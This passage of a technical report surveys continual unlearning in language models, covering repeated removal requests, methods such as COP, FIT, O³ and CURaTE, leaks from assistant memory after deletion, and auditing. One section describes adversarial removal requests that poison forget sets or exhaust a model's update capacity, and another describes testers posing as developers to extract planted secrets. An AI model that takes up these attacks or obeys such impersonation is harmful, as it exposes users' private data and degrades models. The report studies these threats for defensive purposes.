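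A later update can bring Anna's address back, for instance if its retain loss trains the model on text about Linden Street. It can also reduce the model's utility further. If each request left the model with 99% of its previous utility, 100 requests would leave it with $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. In a similar example from Ren and colleagues, a loss of 3% per request adds up to about 45% after 20 requests. They add that the loss per request is often much larger than 3%.

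### Why later requests do more damage

The loss per request can also grow. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, removed 20 TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, in five requests of four authors each. With NPO and retain training, the first request cut the model's utility by 8%. The next four cut the remaining utility by 7%, 15%, 19% and 40%, leaving about 35% of the original, even though the researchers halved the learning rate after every request.

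Wuerkaixi and colleagues call one of the causes cascading degradation. Removing facts about the first authors also lowered the model's confidence in facts about authors due to be removed later. By the fifth request, the facts it targeted were already partly lost, but the method still treated them as intact. This is harmful with gradient ascent, whose steps grow as the right answer becomes less probable. In a simple classifier, if earlier removals have lowered that probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the first step of the next removal is five times as large. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that, in such a classifier, removing one set of data makes the later removal of a related set change the model more.

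For comparison, they removed each group of authors from a fresh copy of the original model, with settings that produced about the same amount of forgetting. Removing the groups in sequence reduced utility more, and the gap grew with each request. They also tried removing all the authors so far in one joint operation, again matching the amount of forgetting. Utility then declined only mildly, while in the sequence it fell steeply. This is clearer evidence of harm from repetition than MUSE's test with four requests, which didn't separate that harm from the harm of removing more text.

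Removal requests interfere with each other most when they are similar. Removing a Harry Potter novel after removing a batch of news articles did less harm than removing one novel straight after another. Requests to remove home addresses are very similar, so they may interfere with each other badly.

Ren and colleagues mention that a company could avoid the problem by going back to the original model each time and removing everything requested so far in one operation. They cite work in which a random 5% of the forget set was enough for comparable forgetting, so the growing list might not require much more computation. But the company would have to keep the original model, which still contains every removed fact, and at least some of the text that people asked it to delete. Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider joint removal unrealistic, but it did better in their own comparison, so it still seems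 the first thing to try for a company that may lawfully keep this material.

ALKN, their method for companies that can't do this, is a form of task-vector unlearning with three changes. It weakens the training when the model has already partly forgotten the target, steers each request towards weights that earlier requests did not use, and lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests did use. In the same test on Phi-1.5, utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453, a loss of 13%. The paper's introduction says ALKN keeps over 95% of utility, but it kept less than that in this test.

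### When edits pile up

Knowledge editing has a similar problem. ROME calculates each edit to disturb a sample of existing facts as little as possible, but the sample doesn't include the company's earlier edits. If Westford's key resembles Eastford's, editing Westford's mayor can disturb an earlier edit to Eastford's mayor. Damage builds up over successive edits with both ROME and MEMIT.

Later editing methods have had mixed results. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that a sample of existing facts hardly uses. UniErase, which builds on such methods, first trains the model to refuse whenever a special token follows a question, then edits the weights so that the model produces this token when asked about a removed fact. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, tested UniErase on TOFU with three successive removal requests. The score on removed facts fell from 0.51 to 0.06, while the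 score on retained authors fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. But after ten successive requests about real people, UniErase didn't remove enough of the targeted knowledge. It also works only on facts that fit the form of a subject, a relation and an object.

PISCES, which edits the weights linked to a concept, did much worse. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 300 successive requests on two models. After 60 requests, neither model resembled its reference model at all, on removed or retained text. By the end, Llama-3-8B scored at chance level on the general exam MMLU.

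### Keeping each update away from earlier ones

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* introduces Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which is meant to stop new removals from disturbing old ones. It is an addition to methods such as NPO.

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights $W$. An update $\Delta W$ changes the layer's output for that input by $\Delta W x$. If $\Delta W x = 0$ for every input that the layer received during Anna's removal, the update doesn't change the layer's outputs for those inputs.

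After each removal, COP runs the forget set through the model and collects the inputs to every layer. It finds the main directions in which these inputs vary and stores them as the columns of a matrix $V$, at right angles to each other and of length 1. For the next request, the removal method computes its gradient $G$ as usual, including the retain loss, and COP replaces it with

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

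The product $VV^{\top}x$ is the part of $x$ that lies along the stored directions. If $x$ lies entirely along them, then $VV^{\top}x = x$ and $\tilde G x = 0$.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, with Anna's removal using the direction $(1, 0)$ and a neighbour's request producing the input $(0.6, 0.8)$. An ordinary step that changes the response to the neighbour's input by one unit also changes the response to Anna's by 0.6. COP removes the part of the step that lies along Anna's direction, leaving $(0, 0.8)$. This keeps the response to Anna's input the same but changes the response to the neighbour's by only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The neighbour's removal is therefore slower, especially when the two requests have a lot in common.

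COP prevents the retain loss from making the model relearn Anna's address. It also prevents the forget loss from suppressing the address further, which would reduce the model's utility for no benefit. The company needs to store only the directions, not her page or any old gradients.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper proves that if an example meets certain conditions after its removal, the model's output for that example stays exactly the same through every later request, however large the steps are. There are three conditions:

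- The projection has to apply to the change actually made to the weights. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before using it, so projecting only the gradient isn't enough.
- Every weight that training can change has to belong to a projected linear layer. The token embeddings, biases and normalisation settings have to stay frozen.
- Every input that the example sends to every layer has to lie within the stored directions.

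The experiments relaxed all three conditions. They used a variant of Adam after the projection, trained some weights that COP doesn't project, and kept at most 256 new directions per layer for each request. The evidence for COP therefore comes from its test results rather than the theorem. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that COP preserves what the first removal achieved. If the model would still have given out Anna's address in reply to a rephrased question, COP doesn't fix that. A rephrased question may also produce inputs outside the stored directions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

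The method also limits how many requests a layer can take. A layer with 2,048 inputs, the usual width in Llama-3.2-1B, has 2,048 independent directions. If every request used its full allowance of 256, eight requests would use them all, and no later request could change the layer. A company can store fewer directions per request, but then each old removal has less protection.

### COP's results

Both tests made five removal requests. The TOFU test removed facts about ten authors, and the other test removed facts about 20 of the 200 famous people in RWKU, a benchmark about people whom models know from ordinary training. Extraction strength and word overlap measure how much of the removed answers the model still produces. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B after the fifth request.

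| Method | TOFU utility | TOFU extraction strength | RWKU utility | RWKU word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.89 | 0.497 | 0.72 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.224 | 0.03 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent + COP | 0.566 | 0.12 | 0.485 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.456 | 0.05 | 0.603 | 0.12 |
| NPO + COP | 0.571 | 0.06 | 0.605 | 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 0.554 | 0.08 | 0.620 | 0.13 |
| SimNPO + COP | 0.600 | 0.09 | 0.720 | 0.15 |
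| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.056 | 0.07 | 0.559 | 0.03 |
| The same + COP | 0.477 | 0.11 | 0.569 | 0.04 |
| O³ | 0.639 | 0.51 | 0.062 | 0.03 |
| ALKN | 0.040 | 0.03 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

COP helped most with the methods that collapsed without it. The gain on TOFU was small for SimNPO, which was already fairly stable. Utility on RWKU often ended above its starting value because the retain loss trained the models on some of the same questions that the utility score uses. With NPO on RWKU, COP increased forgetting but did not change utility.

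These results are better evidence about utility than about whether old facts return. The forgetting scores average over all requests so far, and with the ordinary methods they mostly fell or stayed level as requests accumulated. They show no sign that later removals brought earlier facts back, but an average over ten authors could hide the return of one address. Each result also comes from a single run, which makes it less reliable because the scores are so erratic. On RWKU, the model's utility under plain gradient ascent was 0.004 after the fourth request and 0.366 after the fifth. The tests didn't include relearning or other attempts to extract the removed facts.

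A better removal method may reduce the need for a separate safeguard. Zare Zade and colleagues used attention smoothing to remove 90% of the TOFU authors in nine steps. The average of its utility and forgetting scores stayed close to 75 out of 100, while the average for gradient ascent collapsed immediately and the average for NPO declined steadily. But they measured forgetting only on the authors removed in the latest step, so they would not have detected a return of knowledge about the earlier ones.

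### Hundreds of requests

Five or ten requests are few for a company with millions of users. Xu, Du and colleagues designed FIT for longer sequences of requests. When a request arrives, FIT discards text that largely repeats earlier requests, so that the model doesn't unlearn the same common words repeatedly. It estimates how strongly the model depends on the remaining text and uses a more cautious removal method where the dependence is strong. It then updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that text.

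Discarding repeated text risks discarding a different fact, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look almost the same. FIT therefore keeps a similar passage in the request if leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss.

The experiment used 600 invented texts containing personal details, creative work or harmful claims. Its two scores measure how closely the model matches a reference model on removed and on retained text, and 1 is a perfect match. A model that produces gibberish scores 0 on both, so it can't pass for one that has forgotten well. These are the scores on Llama-3-8B, with removed text first and retained text second:

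| Method | After 60 requests | After 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| NPO + KL | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

FIT lasted best, although its scores also fell. The model's MMLU score was close to the reference model's (65.6 against 66.0). On Qwen3-14B, a larger model, the MMLU score also changed little, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 74.3% after 300 requests, compared with 84.8% for the reference model. Testing on MMLU alone would have missed this loss.

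ALKN got through 300 requests in FIT's experiment, but in COP's tests its utility had collapsed by the third. The requests differed in size. One request in COP's TOFU test covered 40 questions and answers, while FIT drew its 300 requests from only 600 texts, so each covered fewer than two texts on average. The number of requests a method can handle therefore means little unless we know how much each request removed. The models and settings also differed, and ALKN may be hard to tune.

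### An adapter that switches on when needed

The remaining methods leave the original weights alone. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, proposed O³, which puts all removals into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a layer with weights $W$, the output becomes $Wx + ABx$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices and only they change. Training teaches the adapter to give random answers or refusals to questions about the forget set. To keep requests apart, it also penalises

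$$\lVert (A_{t-1})^{\top} A_t \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{t-1}$ and $A_t$ are the matrices before and after the latest request. The penalty is zero when the new directions are at right angles to the old ones, which is the same idea as COP's, though O³ encourages the separation and COP enforces it. A detector compares each incoming question with the removed material and decides how strongly to apply the adapter. O³ needs no retain set.

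In the COP experiments on TOFU, O³ kept nearly all of the model's utility but left an extraction strength of 0.51, probably because the detector let many questions about removed authors through to the original model. On RWKU, it forgot well but lost most of the model's utility. When Bae and colleagues ran O³ on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, its score on retained authors fell from 0.97 to 0.09. In their test on school science questions, O³ cut accuracy on the removed topics to between 5% and 21%, but it stopped working when the questions were reworded even slightly.

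### Lists of things to refuse

Bae and colleagues' method, CURaTE, only decides whether to refuse a question. Before the language model goes into use, they train a separate small model to turn questions into vectors, with paraphrases close together and questions that merely look alike far apart. Each removal request adds a vector to a list. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most similar vector on the list and refuses to answer if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

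CURaTE adds a request in 0.04 seconds and checks a question in 0.01 seconds. Methods that train the model or an adapter take about three to five and a half minutes to add a request. In a test with ten rounds of requests from three people each, CURaTE refused effectively and hardly affected other answers. In the final round, across four benchmarks, it refused 93% of the questions it should have, and 90% of its refusals were correct. It did worse on harmless questions that resembled removed ones. On a test of common misconceptions, the score for such questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59.

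ICCU, from Pan and Wang, stores written rules instead. It groups the texts in a request by topic and has a language model write one refusal rule for each group. The company can then discard the texts. When a question is close to a stored topic, a language model reads the relevant rules and judges whether any applies. The order of requests makes no difference, and withdrawing a request only requires deleting its rules. On Qwen3-14B, the system refused at least 94% of hazardous questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and 3% of questions from MMLU. But a rule precise enough to protect Anna has to name her, so the company still keeps a record connecting her with a removed address.

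Neither scheme changes the model, so new removals can't undo old ones. Utility can still decline as requests accumulate, because each new entry on the list can only add refusals. Suppose each entry wrongly blocked one in 100,000 unrelated questions. If the errors were independent, 10,000 entries would block nearly 10% of them. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that ten rounds don't show what would happen with thousands or millions of requests, and that they haven't fully tested the system against deliberate attempts to get around it. The facts also stay in the weights, so these schemes offer no protection once somebody else has a copy of the model.

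### What later training does to old removals

Besides carrying out removal requests, developers fine-tune models for new tasks, merge them with other models and eventually replace them.

Evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on unrelated text brings back removed knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Llama-3-8B models on retained text, unrelated text and a mixture of the two, with no removed text. FIT stayed closest to the reference model after fine-tuning on the mixture, and also after they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but it was not clearly ahead after fine-tuning on retained or unrelated text alone. Ren and colleagues leave open whether further training to make a chatbot follow instructions could undo a removal. COP's projection works with any loss, so a developer could also use it during ordinary fine-tuning, though someone who downloads the model would have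 no reason to.

Merging averages the weights of two models trained from the same original. If removing Anna's address changed one model's weights by $d$ and the other model never had that removal, an equal average contains only $d/2$. Whether that is enough to keep her address hidden depends on the method, so the company has to test the merged model as if it were new.

A model retrained from random weights keeps none of the old updates. If the new web text includes a page with Anna's old address, the model may learn it again, so the company has to filter the text or repeat the removal. Continuing to train the old model on that text is hardly safer, because knowledge tends to come back quickly after approximate removal. CURaTE and ICCU have an advantage because the company can put the same list or rules in front of the new model.

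After every such update, the company should retest all removals, old and new. With 100 requests a month and one test per request, retesting everything after each monthly round would take 30,000 tests over two years. The company also has to check each result individually. If Anna's address is the only one of 2,400 removed facts to return, she will lose the whole benefit of the removal, but the average score will barely change.

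### Requests that are meant to do harm

Anyone who can ask for a removal can also try to damage the model. Xu, Du and colleagues consider an attacker who sends many requests until the model breaks down. With gradient ascent, 60 requests would have been enough to break Llama-3-8B. Against COP, an attacker could use up the free directions in each layer, so that later honest requests have no effect.

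A single request can also be harmful if the company accepts text from the person who makes it. Ren and colleagues cite work in which researchers lowered a model's utility by poisoning the text to be forgotten. Many removal methods penalise every word in that text, so an attacker could hide one address in pages of ordinary phrases and make the model worse at using those phrases. Someone could also make a false request. For example, a politician might ask a company to remove a true report of a conviction by claiming that it is private.

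Requiring proof of identity and limiting the number of requests would stop the crudest attacks. It would also help if the company accepted only a statement of the fact, such as Anna's name and old address, and chose the text for the update itself. A mistaken update to the weights is harder to undo than a mistaken refusal rule, because later updates build on it. The company should therefore check each request before changing the weights, and keep an earlier copy of the model in case it has to start again.

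## Where can the fact survive outside the model's weights?

If a company keeps an earlier copy of the model as a safeguard, that copy still contains every fact the company has since removed. The product's stored documents, search index, saved notes, cache of recent answers and backups can also contain those facts. The system may copy text from any of these into the prompt, and the model can then output a fact that its weights no longer contain.

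*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then gave the six resulting models a persistent memory. Five of the six then scored higher on the questions they were meant to have forgotten.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that an application keeps its saved notes in ordinary searchable storage. Deleting a note is as simple as deleting a record from a directory. But the system keeps making new copies, and deletion works only if the company finds them all.

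### From a guest list to a cached answer

Suppose a friend of Anna Keller's uploads a wedding guest list that gives Anna's address as 14 Linden Street to an assistant. The system splits the file into short chunks and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can find chunks related to a question. Later, another process reads the friend's files and chats and writes a profile of the friend that includes Anna's address. When the friend asks where to send a birthday card, the assistant answers from the profile, and the system caches the answer.

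If the friend then deletes the guest list, the profile and the cached answer remain. Xu and colleagues call this split forgetting, meaning that removal works in one place while another still gives out the fact. Their survey lists an action and a check for most of these places, which for Anna's address would be roughly as follows:

| Where the address is | What the company has to do | How it can check |
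|---|---|---|
| Guest list | Delete the line from every saved version | Search for the address in several wordings |
| Chunks | Delete them and cut up the remaining text again | Look at neighbouring chunks that overlap |
| Embeddings and index | Delete the entries and rebuild the index on every server | Repeat searches that used to find the line |
| Profile | Rewrite it from the remaining sources | Ask about Anna without mentioning the list |
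| Cached answer | Clear it, along with answers to similar questions | Ask about the birthday card again |
| Backups | Delete them, or repeat the removal after any restore | Restore a test copy and search it |

The order of these steps matters. If the company deletes the list at noon and clears the cache at one, the assistant can give out the address for another hour. The chat about the birthday card also contains the address, so the address may end up in the profile again if the profile is rewritten before the company deals with that chat.

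Deleted text can also stay on disk. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested mem0, a memory framework for assistants, on six messages that contained three secrets, including a door code. After deletion, no active memory contained any of the secrets, but all three were still in mem0's files. Its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and the file behind its search index also still contained them.

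### Deleting the record but not the summary

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a secret survives in a summary. They planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 50 conversation histories. There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an assistant that produced the right one almost certainly didn't guess it. The assistant's memory held either the user's original messages or a summary of key personal facts. After each kind of deletion, the researchers asked the assistant for the code directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and posed as developers who wanted a full printout.

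When the memory held the original messages, Gemma 3 12B revealed 79% of the codes before deletion and none afterwards. When the memory held summaries, the model revealed 21% of the codes both before and after only the original messages were deleted. GPT-4o-mini revealed 22% after the same deletion. Deletion had no measurable effect in this second case because the assistants were answering from the summaries.

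Three other procedures reduced leakage to zero: deleting the code from every store, replacing it everywhere with a redaction mark, and writing new summaries from the cleaned messages. The result for new summaries changed between versions of the paper. Xu and colleagues cite earlier leakage figures of 0.11 for Gemma and 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini, and in an earlier abstract Chen and colleagues credited only deletion and redaction with reaching zero. The revised result is easier to explain, because a summary can't contain a random code that isn't in its source text. If some leakage remained, an old copy had probably survived somewhere.

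The 20% figure may be too low for an address. Summaries drop most random codes because the codes look unimportant, but a list of key personal facts is supposed to include a home address. Chen and colleagues also counted only exact copies of the codes and didn't test caches or later conversations.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) set up pairs of assistants, told a secret code to one in each pair and used the other as a control. They then deleted the message containing the code. One direct question still recovered it from about two thirds of the assistants that had been told it, and from none of the controls. This doesn't show how often summaries retain deleted secrets, because the "summary" in the main experiment was a word-for-word copy of all the messages.

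A second experiment in the same paper is more worrying for Anna. The memory stored a code only as three labelled parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three models still produced the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for "14 Linden Street" would likewise miss a memory that stored the street name in one note and the house number in another.

Even a test of the assistant's answers can miss a leak. With one answer format, the scoring program checked the wrong field, so it recorded no leaks from Mistral and Phi-3, even though about three quarters of their replies to the first set of questions contained the code.

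### Commercial assistants after deletion

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five AI assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with up to 83 personal details each, gave the assistants these details in ordinary conversations, deleted all chats and saved memories, and asked about the details again. On average, ChatGPT disclosed the right detail in 17.8% of answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. When they asked ChatGPT directly for details from ordinary conversations, the rate was 35.0% with saved memory on and 26.7% after deletion.

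These rates are rough. Copilot disclosed 23.8% of the details on direct questions in one condition and 1.9% in another, although it had originally stored more in the second. Some correct answers may be guesses, because a detail such as relationship status has few possible values. Jarin and colleagues chose unusual values to limit this. An outside tester also can't see whether a detail survived in a hidden store, in a cache or because its deletion hadn't finished.

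The products' own memory pages are an unreliable record of what the products store. With ordinary conversations, specific questions revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the details than those pages showed. Anna's friend could find no mention of Anna on the page, but the assistant could still reveal her address when asked.

### Removing a fact from weights and memory together

If the weights and the memory both contain a fact and it is removed from only one, the other can restore it. The model may state the fact from its weights, and the assistant may then save that answer as a new memory. The fact can also return to the weights if the company later trains the model on saved conversations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* and propose a method for removing facts from both places.

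The method first blocks the deleted memories from searches, then removes them along with anything derived only from them. It keeps derived items that other memories still support. It then updates the model's weights. Training on the forget set pushes the model's output probabilities towards those of a model with random weights, so that the model becomes uncertain. The update also includes ordinary training on the retain set.

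They tested it on II-Medical-8B, a medical model, with a memory of 2,000 entries and 100 exam questions to forget. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Version | Questions to forget | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| Memory deletion only | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Weight update only | 74.3 | 91.0 |
| Both | 73.0 | 92.5 |

Searches of the memory always found the targeted items before deletion and never found them afterwards. The model still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly. A good medical model can answer many exam questions it has never seen, so this score does not show that the deletion failed. The original model scored 78.4% on this exam without any memory. On another exam, accuracy was still 72% with a memory rebuilt without the deleted items.

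The 92.5% on unseen questions suggests the opposite problem, that the method may have suppressed answers the model could have inferred anyway. If the two sets of questions are equally hard, a model never trained on the forgotten ones should get about 90% of them right. Confirming this would require such a reference model, which the experiment didn't include. An address would make a cleaner test, because it can't be inferred from general knowledge.

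Wang and colleagues also didn't test for backflow over time. In the memory test, they stored items, asked about them, deleted them and checked the result, but they didn't check again after further conversations or another update to the weights, when the deleted facts would be expected to return.

### Dependency closure

To say what a complete removal has to cover, Xu and colleagues define a dependency closure. In simplified notation,

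$$\text{Cl} = \text{Seed} \,\cup\, \text{Desc}(\text{Seed}) \,\cup\, \text{Restore}.$$

The seed is everything that directly holds the fact, which here is the guest list. Its descendants (Desc) are everything the system derived from it, such as the chunks, the profile and the cached answer. The last set contains anything that could bring the fact back, such as a backup. A copy of Anna's address that reached the assistant from an unrelated source belongs in the closure only if the request covers it.

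The definition describes what the company must deal with, but to find it, the company needs a record of which text went into each summary. When Saleh and colleagues deleted or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted message, recovery fell to zero, but their benchmark had a complete record of those links, which a real system may lack.

Deleting everything that a cautious record links to a fact can also remove far too much. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains that deleting one message may require deleting every later message in the conversation, since the model may have drawn on it for each reply. In the mem0 test, *Forget the Lineage* tried a stricter deletion method, which removed all the secrets. But mem0 shows the last ten messages to the model that writes its memories, so almost everything written later counted as derived from the secrets. Only one of 11 memories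 survived, and only three of 130 in a larger run.

A company can reduce this loss by showing the model fewer old messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* proposes a system called DeLLM that does this, choosing the messages in each prompt so that fewer replies depend on any one of them. The company has to build this in before Anna's friend asks for a deletion.

### Test coverage

Xu and colleagues also propose two numbers for reporting how much of the system a company has tested. They list the paths by which the fact could come out, such as a search, a cached answer or a restored backup, and calculate

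$$\text{Cov}_{\text{test}} = \frac{\sum_p w_p z_p}{\sum_p w_p}, \qquad \text{Cov}_{\text{pass}} = \frac{\sum_p w_p z_p b_p}{\sum_p w_p}.$$

Here $w_p$ is the weight given to path $p$, and $z_p$ is 1 if the company finished testing that path and 0 if it didn't. The value $b_p$ is 1 if those tests found no more of the fact than a limit set in advance. If the company tests six of eight equally weighted paths and five pass, test coverage is 75% and pass coverage is 62.5%.

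Reporting both numbers distinguishes a failed test from one that was never run. But both depend on how the company divides up the paths. If it splits one passed path into three that also pass, the figures rise to 80% and 70% although the system hasn't changed. Neither number accounts for a path that nobody thought to list, and a stranger needs only one leaking path to get Anna's address. The list is therefore more useful to her than either percentage.

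### Copies outside the company's control

An assistant that sends emails or writes files can put a stored fact in places the company can't reach. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails for an invented user, it disclosed the stored detail they were testing for in 31.9% of cases, although the conversation hadn't mentioned that detail. Deleting the memory afterwards doesn't remove the email from the recipient's inbox.

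The same is true of published weights. If thousands of people downloaded a model before the company removed Anna's address, their copies still contain it, and the company can only publish a corrected version and ask them to switch. Someone with both versions might then find the address by comparing them. Xu and colleagues cite work in which comparing a model's versions before and after an unlearning update revealed what had been removed.

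A fact can survive in models fine-tuned from the original. If a hospital adapted the old weights for its own use, its model may still contain the address even after the company corrects the original. The company could publish the change it made to the weights for the hospital to add to its own model, much as developers add and subtract task vectors. The hospital would have to test the result, since its own training may have altered the weights that the correction relies on.

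Unlike a fine-tuned copy, a model trained on another model's outputs starts with its own weights, so it learns the address only if those outputs reveal it. For a rarely mentioned address, the risk is probably much smaller than with a fine-tuned copy. But if a training conversation did include the address, later removing it from the first model doesn't remove it from the second.

The company can ask everyone it knows has a copy to delete the fact, whoever is legally responsible for those copies. A reply confirming the request may mean only that the message arrived. Even if the other company deleted the record, it may have missed a summary, or a server that was offline may reconnect and restore the old copy. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting verified removals separately from suppression, from requests sent to others, and from copies that nobody could check. They also rule out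 narrowing the scope of a request afterwards to exclude copies that failed their tests or were never tested. Under that rule, a company that has cleaned its own systems but published the old weights can't tell Anna that her address is gone.

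## Can an outsider verify that a fact is gone?

Suppose the company never published its model's weights and tells Anna Keller that her address is gone from the model. She can ask the chatbot where she lives, but an answer of "I don't know" would look the same whether the company had retrained the model or added a filter.

Anna, the requester, knows the fact and perhaps one of the pages it came from. The company, as the provider, holds the weights, the training text and the logs. An auditor, such as a regulator or a hired laboratory, checks the provider's claim but sees only what the provider chooses or is legally required to show.

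The provider, the requester and the auditor can't simply trust one another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that a provider may want to keep data that makes its model better, and that requesters may send altered data or requests meant to damage the model. In earlier experiments, the researchers who tried to recover removed facts had built the unlearned models themselves, so they had more access than an auditor has and less reason to doubt the results.

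### Finding no leaks

If each answer reveals the address with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers all fail to reveal it is $(1-p)^n$. An auditor who finds no leaks can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The largest leak rate that remains possible is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 40 answers, the number of questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, $p_{\max}$ is about 7%. At that rate, a stranger would have a better than even chance of getting the address within ten tries. With 3,000 answers, $p_{\max}$ is 0.1%, and the stranger would need about 700 tries for the same chance. A company with 10,000 removals would need 30 million answers to reach 0.1% for each one.

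The bound applies only to the kind of question the auditor sampled. If the auditor uses 30 wordings and collects 100 answers to each, the 3,000 answers are not independent trials. If one wording in 50 reliably produces the address, the chance that all 30 miss it is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. The auditor would then see 3,000 answers without the address, even though a stranger with the right wording could reliably get it. Drawing a new wording for each answer avoids this problem, but the result is still an average over the auditor's wordings, and an attacker can search for the wording that works best.

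### No model to compare with

For a fact that is easy to guess, such as Anna's blood type, the auditor also needs a reference model retrained without the forget set. Such a model usually doesn't exist, and Xu and colleagues describe the retraining as often infeasible. Because training is partly random, one reference model would give only a rough idea of the normal range. The company would probably have to train it, so the auditor would be checking one of the company's models against another.

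*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable". It replaces comparison with that model with a statistical test of independence, roughly a test of whether the model's output still depends on the removed information. It proves that a model that meets this independence condition and keeps enough utility counts as approximately unlearned in the usual sense. The auditor would no longer need the retrained model, but would still need genuine outputs to test.

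Retraining may also be the wrong standard for protecting other people's data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues argue in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that imitating perfect retraining can expose the data of people who never asked for deletion. For example, a service might publish the exact median salary of a group and recalculate it after every deletion. Someone who contributed several invented salaries could then delete them one by one and learn other people's salaries as the median moves to them.

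### Membership inference on large training sets

An auditor who has Anna's page could test whether it still looks like training data. The strongest tests of this kind also need reference models. In one such test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the auditor trains many models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models have trained on any given text. The auditor then checks whether the audited model's loss on that text is more typical of the models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

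Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to test how well this attack works on language models. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. With 128 reference models per attack and one pass through the training data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model it was 0.553.

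The AUC rose when a model was trained on the same text more than once. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Attacks that need no reference models often do no better than guessing. Some earlier work reported an AUC of about 0.8 for them, but the unseen texts in those tests were newer than the training texts, so the attacks may have been detecting how old the texts were.

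This makes a negative result nearly useless for an audit of a large model. If the test could barely detect Anna's page in the training data before removal, its failure to detect the page afterwards is little evidence that the page is gone. An auditor should therefore run the test on the original model first. Even a good membership test would not answer Anna's question, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily the attack identified a text and how easily someone could extract it from the model.

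The auditor also has to check for too much forgetting, which MUSE found in several unlearning methods. If the model assigns Anna's page a suspiciously low probability, the company has probably changed the model, but the low probability is also a sign that the page was once in the training data.

### The same weights with or without the data

The provider decides which tests to show. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that companies could present only the results that make a removal look complete. They cite work in which the same model passed one test of unlearning and failed another.

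Access to the weights would only partly solve this problem. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model did not train on certain data, because different data can lead to the same weights.

Their argument relies on the fact that each training step averages the changes computed from a batch of examples. Suppose Anna's page would raise some weight by 0.3 and a recipe would raise it by 0.1, so a batch of the two raises it by 0.2. Two other pages that would each raise it by 0.2 have the same effect. A company could keep its model unchanged, replace the first batch with the second in its records, and claim it never trained on Anna's page.

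A real model has billions of weights, so the replacement batch will match only approximately. Large batches make the match closer. If $\bar g$ is the average update from a batch of $b$ random examples, $\mu$ the average over all possible examples, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the updates from single examples, then

$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar g - \mu\rVert \ge r\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,r^2}.$$

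As the batch size $b$ grows, almost every batch gives almost the same update, so a replacement batch gets easier to find. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. They tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, drawing random batches without the removed image and picking the one whose update was closest to the original. The weights after a forged step differed from the real ones by less than $10^{-4}$, and by about $10^{-6}$ with suitably large batches.

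They conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure the provider followed. This fits the definition of exact unlearning, which concerns a distribution over models rather than any single finished model.

Despite this argument, the weights are still useful as evidence. If Anna's address appeared on only one page, a model that recites it almost certainly trained on that page or a copy. A model that doesn't recite it is harder to judge, because the auditor would see the same thing after a real removal and after many kinds of fake removal.

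### Faked answers

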